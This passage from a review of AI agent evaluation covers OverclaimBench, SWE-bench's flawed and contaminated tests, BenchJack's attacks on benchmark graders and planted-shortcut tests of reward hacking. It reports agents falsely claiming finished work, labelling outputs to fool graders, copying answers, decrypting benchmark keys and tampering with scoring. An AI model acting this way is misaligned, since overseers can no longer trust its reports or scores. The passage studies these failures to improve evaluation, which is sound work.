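| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 96% |
| All runs | 32% | 53% | 80% |

Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews and had 40. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Grok-4.6 rarely lied outright but usually didn't mention the work it had skipped. Some omissions were cleverly worded, as when GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules of a program but had read from only 136 of them.

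The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs, and most of its disagreements were over whether a misleading report was an omission or an explicit claim. This consistency doesn't prove that the verdicts were correct, but the judge's task was fairly simple because it already had the list of untouched files.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Runs that made an explicit false claim missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file and 77% for runs that admitted a gap. Admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot, so the comparison doesn't show that candid agents are worse reviewers. A user who reads an admission at least knows that some of the work remains.

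### What raised and lowered overclaiming

The rates varied widely between jobs. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

Smyth and colleagues also tested delegation with six of the models. They required subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job) in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. The rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%.

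Together these figures mean that misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30% with delegation. A user therefore receives fewer false reports, although an agent that falls short is less likely to say so. One plausible reason is that the main agent has to rely on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

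The benchmark has only five jobs, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The overall rate of 80% therefore describes long, tedious reviews and probably overstates the problem for short tasks. The researchers also developed the jobs mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made Claude models score worse.

### Failed runs that end in a claim of success

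The browser study measured the share of declared successes that were false. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this and how often agents noticed a failure, which may also matter to a developer deciding whether to trust an agent. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, used simulated robot arms to attempt 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. An attempt did not end when the agent reached the goal. The agent had to decide when it was finished, and a separate program scored the result without showing the agent the score.

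Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. Both agents succeeded at most tasks, so only 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false. The published rates for the browser agents imply that they also declared the task finished in roughly four in five failed runs.

Bai and colleagues then showed a fresh model only the final camera images that the agent had already received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh model was the same model that controlled the robot. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. Automatic checks on each grasp and placement can miss failures in which every piece is secure but the robot has built the wrong thing. These checks slightly reduced the share of failures that ended in a claim of success,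 from 87.5% to 81.2%, but didn't raise the success rate.

Some agents make the opposite mistake and don't report work they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated household agents two scores. *W* is 1 if the world ends in the required state, and *B* is 1 only if *W* is 1 and the agent also ends with a correct report. An agent that switches on a lamp as required and then wanders around until its steps run out scores 1 on *W* and 0 on *B*. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state almost equally often (40.4% and 39.9%), but their scores on *B* were 37.1% and 17.4%, because InternVL3.5-38B often did the job and never reported it. A benchmark that published only *B* would make InternVL3.5-38B look much less capable than Doubao-Seed-1.8.

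### Error, deception or habit

A false report can be an honest mistake. The agent that received a forged success code was careless, but it had been misled. InternVL3.5-38B's unreported successes suggest that some agents are bad at tracking a task's progress. In the proof review, some agents that certified a defective proof had restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the one on the page.

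Carelessness is a less convincing explanation when an agent opens one file and claims to have read 240. Nothing in its environment misled it, and its own tool calls contradicted the claim. This would be deception in the full sense only if the agent also represented the claim as false when it made the claim. The transcripts don't establish that, and Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming doesn't require a judgement about intent.

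Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training might produce false reports without either an honest mistake or a plan to deceive. If graders see only a summary of the work, a confident account of a complete review may score higher than an admission of gaps, so training rewards the false claim directly. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported. It would then never have had to learn to claim completion only when it had done the work, and false reports would appear only on longer and more tedious jobs.

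OpenAI's experience with its o3 model supports the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Learning to admit that a task is impossible apparently doesn't teach a model to admit that it skipped work it could have done.

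The remedy depends on why the agent's report is false. An agent that misreports by mistake needs to look at the result again before it reports, as Yin and colleagues recommend for browser agents. If training has rewarded false claims, a second look will not be enough, and the reward has to change.

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from the answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting that it cheated does not lower the model's reward for the answer.

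In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, apparently to satisfy a grader that wouldn't count the words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. The model evidently had enough information to report accurately, so the false labels were probably not an honest mistake.

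OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had broken an instruction in half of its answers, it would have hidden or missed 8.8% of its violations.

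The researchers also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool, which scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which received rising accuracy scores from the weak grader but falling scores from a stronger one. Its confessions meanwhile became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will pass inspection. The result is encouraging because graders in real training are often weak, but the experiment was small, and inventing a story may get easier as models improve.

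It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. A model may confess freely when asked directly, even without this training, and a more thorough confession will mention more violations without being more sincere. A stronger test would use situations in which a model without the training lies in its confession, and show that the training stops it from lying. OverclaimBench might provide such situations, since the agent's context already contains the evidence against its false claim.

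OpenAI found that almost all of the missed violations came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore offer little protection against failures like the one in the online shop. An agent that believes it has returned the item won't report that it hasn't, and only checking the order will reveal the problem.

A second model can also check the report against the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's earlier actions. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their random sample of reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same underlying model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A detector this good could supply a training reward, but agents might learn to write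 claims that it misses. They might also learn to claim very little. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving a grader three reports on identical work (one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious) and checking whether only the accurate one scores well.

### What the final state leaves out

An end-state check can't detect a harmful step that leaves no trace in the data it reads. Suppose the agent handling the broken kettle gives itself administrator rights, reads other customers' files, issues the refund and then removes the rights. The database ends up as it would after a legitimate refund. The run would be another "corrupt success" of the kind that Cao, Driouich and Thomas counted.

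Invariants can catch harm, but only if it lasts and someone thought to protect the affected data. In BreakingWeb, 18% of the classifiable failures by the six main browser agents were runs in which the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. A check on the required changes alone would have passed all of these runs. Damage that an agent reverses before it stops, or does outside the database, shows up only in its logs.

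The check can also wrongly fail an agent that finds a different solution. If a customer wants a parcel sent to a new address, one agent might edit the order while another cancels it and places a new one. The customer gets the same parcel either way, but the databases differ, and a program that checks for an edited order will fail the second agent. Yin and colleagues list only the necessary changes and the protected data, which allows more solutions than comparing the whole database with a single correct copy. Someone still has to decide in advance whether a cancelled order is acceptable.

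A check may test the wrong thing. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version. A program that tested only whether the service was up would have missed the error. To catch it, the program would have had to check which version was running.

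## SWE-bench and the grading of code by hidden tests

Developers usually measure coding agents by running tests on the code the agents write. The best-known benchmark of this kind is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 tasks made from real bug reports. Scores on a later version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

### From a bug report to a score

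Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an *issue* (a user's bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developers' fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. These *fail-to-pass* tests check the repair. *Pass-to-pass* tests, which pass either way, are regression tests that check whether a change has broken something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

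The agent receives the issue text and a snapshot of the code from before the fix. It edits the code, and the grader takes the edits as a *patch*, a file listing the changed lines. The grader starts from a clean snapshot, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

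One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that Sphinx formatted the section "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The developers' fix formats the section like the one for ordinary parameters, but only when the setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had finetuned for such tasks, found the right function but changed it to behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the correct text. The patch failed that test and scored zero, although it probably fixed the case the user reported.

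If SWE-Llama had seen the tests, it could have written code that produced the expected text for those inputs and nothing else. An agent that doesn't know what the tests check has to prepare for anything a competent developer might check, and the surest way to do that is to fix the bug properly. This is why hidden tests seemed hard to game. (An agent may still be able to force the tests to report a pass, which the next section covers.)

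### Tests that require more than the issue describes

Hidden tests are fair only if someone who understands the issue can pass them. In one scikit-learn task, the issue was that the library ignored a parameter called "copy". The obvious fix is to make the parameter work. The project's developers deprecated it instead, and their test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

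OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses this example to explain why the company had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a single severe rating excluded it. The screening removed 68.3%. Raters flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2%, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Agents also did better among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from choosing easier tasks.

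The rating form had a scale for tests that reject good solutions, but raters could mention tests that accept bad ones only in a free-text comment. The screening therefore did much less about false passes than about false fails.

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in at least 59.4% of the problems:

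- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require a particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A solution that uses any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks of exactly this type, but their filter evidently missed some.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for things the description leaves out. One pull request in the algebra package SymPy fixed three issues. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
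- **Other faults (5.1%)** fit neither group.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, and faulty tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to all 500. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of how researchers judge code fixes, and add that a rate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. If the audit's verdicts are right, at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, or about 16%.

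That is more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated earlier in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They found 85 problems that none of the top five agents had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI's larger team of reviewers may have caught more faults.

### Answers in the training data

If 82 problems were truly impossible, no model could score above about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, in the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model had apparently memorized this in training.

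*Contamination* means that a model's training data included a benchmark's problems or answers. The risk is high for SWE-bench because its projects are public and most AI developers train on public code. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by comparing models' scores on tasks from before that year with their scores on tasks from that year. Most models scored about the same on both, which the researchers took as a promising sign. However, no model reached 5% on either group, so there were very few correct solutions that memorization could have explained.

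OpenAI had GPT-5 try to extract task details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns of conversation. All three models reproduced specifics of some original fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and the developers' patch, including the correct line numbers. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not how often models reproduced such details, and the examples don't show how much of any model's score comes from memorization.

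Remembering a solution helps a model most on the problems with the worst tests, because the solution can supply a function name or parameter that cannot be inferred from the issue. A model that remembers more can therefore outscore one that is better at programming. Replacing the faulty tests would not remove the contamination, and new problems could have equally faulty tests. Wu and colleagues recommend checking for contamination and faulty tests separately.

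An agent can also look up the answer during the test if the evaluator is careless, because a project's stored history includes the developers' fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its evaluators delete all history after the date of the issue and block network access. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

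### The replacement had similar faults

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and, according to OpenAI, less contamination. None of the models OpenAI probed could reproduce a complete fix from it. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

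Unlike the 59.4%, this rate applies to a whole set of tasks, because the filter covered all 731. It could still be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The faults include overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. A fourth fault is that some tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

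If the audit is right that 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could account for most of those passes but probably not all. The rest may come from correct guesses about a project's conventions or from memory.

### Incomplete fixes that pass

Developers write tests to confirm that their own fix works, and they have no particular reason to anticipate other people's mistakes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which the fix has to change both a function that escapes special characters in text and the code that processes web addresses. The tests check the function's output but never run the code that processes web addresses, so a patch that fixes only the function passes.

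*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps by having language models write plausible but wrong patches for the problems in SWE-bench Verified, then write tests to catch them. These stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, or about 20%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections are debatable. In one task, the developers changed how Django passes a database password to another program, and their code first converts the password to text. The added test uses a password that isn't text, and 25 patches without the conversion fail it. Yu and colleagues call these patches incorrect, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might well have called this a wide test. Wu and colleagues report that, before publishing its main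 results, Yu's team revised or removed the new tests in 53 tasks because they depended on details of the developers' own fix.

PatchDiff, another study that Wu and colleagues review, gives a more cautious figure. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the PatchDiff researchers ran all of a project's tests on 877 passing patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. They also compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix and found suspicious differences in 260. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't settle the other 51, usually because the issue left the correct behaviour open. An earlier manual review of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. The samples differ too much to average, but even the lowest figure is large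 compared with the one or two points that often separate neighbouring agents on the leaderboard.

### What maintainers would merge

*Maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes a software project accepts, care whether they can read and extend the code as well as whether it behaves correctly. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis counted changes that failed the hidden tests as rejected and used the maintainers' reviews only for those that passed.

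The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, without being told which ones were human-written. They accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, or standards change, so a raw acceptance rate would understate the quality of the models' fixes.

METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of problems and maintainers would accept its changes on 34%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68 = 50%, which shrinks the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate from 36 percentage points to 20. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

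Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The baseline acceptance rate comes from only 47 human fixes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the model in the example could have an adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap might reflect a strict reviewer.

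Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality (such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions), breaking code elsewhere in the project, or not fixing the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the issue. Where earlier models failed tests, Claude 4 Opus mostly produced changes that worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

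Maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap. They also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and put about 85% of the human fixes at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change above that mark as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

METR attaches several caveats to these results:

- The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human contributors usually respond to a reviewer's comments. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems, so METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work.
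- Reviewers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change. They may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap.
- METR told reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.
- The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and newer models may do better.

METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate. It was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks rapid progress would soon close even a tenfold gap. That depends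 on mergeable work improving as quickly as test scores. In METR's data it improved 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level and shrank when METR included only the models that had led the field at release.

### Rejecting correct work and accepting unmergeable work

False fails lower a score and false passes raise it, so a benchmark with both can produce a plausible total while misjudging many individual tasks. For example, if a model writes mergeable fixes for 50 of 100 problems, but strict tests reject 8 of those fixes and weak tests accept 18 bad ones, the model scores 60 and 26 problems are misjudged. A second model with equally good fixes that also remembered the function names the strict tests require would score 68 without being any better at programming.

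METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit, which seems to contradict this, measured something different. Its reviewers judged whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was valid. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. METR's sample was also small and not random, and one problem in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

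Tests can accept wrong patches or reject valid ones, and correcting one error tends to increase the other. Yu and colleagues added tests to catch wrong patches, and at first these also rejected some valid ones. Loosening a test so that it accepts any function name or warning message will let some wrong patches through. Each new set of tests therefore needs to be checked against human verdicts for both errors.

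If a model is trained on the tests, those that are too strict reward it for guessing what a project's developers happened to do, and those that are too weak reward it for fixing only the visible symptom. Neither kind rewards readable code, which goes unmeasured like the contractor's courtesy and care in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Such tests could be fairer, and private ones would be harder to memorise. An evaluator would still need maintainers to read a sample of the code to find out whether a project could use it. The maintainers would also have to read enough human-written changes to show how often they reject good work.

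## Attacks on the scoring program, and audits that look for them

A hidden test is useful only if the agent can't change how its result reaches the evaluator. SWE-bench's grader restores the test files it has on record but keeps any new files the agent's patch adds. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding one nine-line file can make nearly every test report a pass without fixing the bug.

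### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack to find such weaknesses before an agent under test does. BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in this study, to attack a benchmark in three stages. First, the agent reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the evaluator handles something a tested model could have influenced. It then searches for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from past cases of cheating. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it, and revises it to raise the score on as many tasks as possible.

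The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. Without these restrictions, the audit would show only that someone who controls the computer can make it report any score.

The researchers audited ten benchmarks with a total of about 8,600 tasks. BenchJack's attacks earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The attacks scored below 90% only on AgentBench, a mixture of quite different tasks. The same group had audited eight benchmarks a month earlier, and *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports scores of 100% on six of them.

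| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it enabled the main attack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes affect the grading | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The grader runs code that the agent supplied | 2 |
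| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn marks without the right work | 1 |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | Meeting an easier condition earns full marks | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the answer steers a model judge | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights | 0 |

Four benchmarks each belong to two classes. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in all, but the number of flaws is a poor guide to how vulnerable a benchmark is. Most flaws affect either one task or every task, so a benchmark with dozens of faulty keyword checks may be safer than one with a single isolation failure.

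### What repairs achieved

The researchers had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, and almost all of the original attacks stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the repaired versions, it found new attacks. Only four of the repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

The benchmarks that resisted the second attack had stronger isolation and graders that read results in a fixed format. For the others, Wang and colleagues conclude that patching the code isn't enough. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, the benchmark needs to be redesigned to separate them.

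Four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of vulnerable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop work. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further attacks, and a stronger attacker might find some. A repaired grader must also still pass honest work, which the share of vulnerable tasks doesn't measure.

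### Whether agents cheated in published results

An audit shows what a determined attacker could do. A benchmark can still produce a legitimate score when every task is vulnerable, as long as the agent never looks for the weakness. Evidence that a published result is inflated therefore has to come from the runs that produced it.

Wang and colleagues mention that the developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the projects' stored history. If it could not have solved any of those problems itself, it would have scored about 61%.

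Other evidence suggests that successful cheating can be rare when the grader is well protected. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. Language models read the record of every run, and the researchers checked each suspected exploit by hand. The researchers found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code.

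Eight attempts to exploit the tasks themselves earned some credit. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks. The benchmark was built with unusual care. Before accepting a task, the builders told agents to cheat on it, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. Exploits may succeed more often on benchmarks that have not been tested this way.

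### Correcting a score after publication

Anthropic has revised its published results several times after finding that its models had obtained answers improperly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in early February. According to its list of changes, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% on 17 February because an improved detector had found three more instances of cheating.

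On 6 March Anthropic corrected two scores on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how, in one case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Evaluation awareness led directly to a higher score in this case.

Anthropic corrected the two BrowseComp scores by different rules. For the single-agent score, it marked three newly detected answers, out of 1,266, as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, the detector flagged eleven answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.94%.

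Marking a flagged answer wrong probably understates what the model can do, since it might have found the answer honestly. Rerunning only the flagged questions gives the model a second attempt that it doesn't get on the others, though here the choice between the two methods made less than a point of difference. Anthropic made a larger correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after the detector flagged nine answers. All of these corrections depend on what the detector catches, and the original detector missed every case described here.

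### Planting a shortcut and watching it

An evaluator who deliberately leaves a shortcut in the environment can record exactly when an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gives each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests. A notice in the folder says that the benchmark's maintainers use these files to validate the tasks. Monitoring software flags the run whenever the agent reads or changes one of the files, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions from its transcript.

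They ran five agents under five instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent used the planted files.

| Model | No extra instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
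| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because an evaluator can ask for honest work but can't name a weakness nobody has discovered. The request for honest work roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the files more often when given the request, and its reasoning in one run included the claim that applying the reference solution was valid problem-solving. When told not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts inside it, and its justification was that the ban covered only reading.

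The rates are a lower bound on cheating in that they exclude agents that cheat by any other route. But they may also be too high, because the notice describes the files without forbidding anyone to open them, so a run without extra instructions can be flagged for behaviour that many users would accept. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the work without it. A keyword search across every file in the working directory would presumably trigger the monitoring too.

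The rates also don't measure a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other tests of reward hacking. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that an agent can pass only by writing code to fit tests that contradict the instructions, and the models did so in 78% to 100% of cases. On EvilGenie, they cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A model's rate on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often it will take a different kind of shortcut.

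### The gap between public and held-out scores

Some shortcuts lie in the data itself, where using them looks like ordinary work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tables of numbers and asked them to build a model that predicts a target column. The agents could measure their error on a public test set as often as they liked. The researchers then scored the final model on a held-out set that the agents never saw, with the shortcut removed.

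In one task, many rows come from the same source, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public test set. Suppose the rows are monthly readings of household electricity use, and each reading is the sum of three independent parts:

- a part that the other columns predict, such as the effect of the size of the house, with variance 3;
- a part due to the household's own habits, which no column predicts, with variance 0.75;
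- noise, with variance 0.25.

A model that learns the first part perfectly has an error variance of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1 on both test sets. Another model predicts each reading by looking up the household's average past reading. If the house doesn't change and there are plenty of past readings, only the noise remains, and this model's typical error on the public set is √0.25 = 0.5. The held-out set contains only new households, so the lookup model has to predict the overall average for them, and its typical error is √(3 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 2.

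| Model | Public error | Held-out error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the columns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Looks up the household | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Learns from the columns, and looks up known households | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Anyone choosing by public error would pick the lookup model, whose error for new customers is twice the honest model's. The model in the last row matches the honest one for new households and beats it for known ones, yet it also has a gap. A gap shows that the public score won't carry over to new cases, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated or that its work is worse.

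Two model judges classed 57.1% of the agents' runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with shared sources and 16.3% for a task with random labels, where there was nothing to learn. On the two tasks with a numerical target, the median gap was 1.005 for runs classed as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the held-out scores, however, and were instructed to count a submission with the expected gap as reward hacking even if it came from ordinary optimisation. Prasad and colleagues therefore treat the match between the judges' classifications and the gaps only as a check on consistency.

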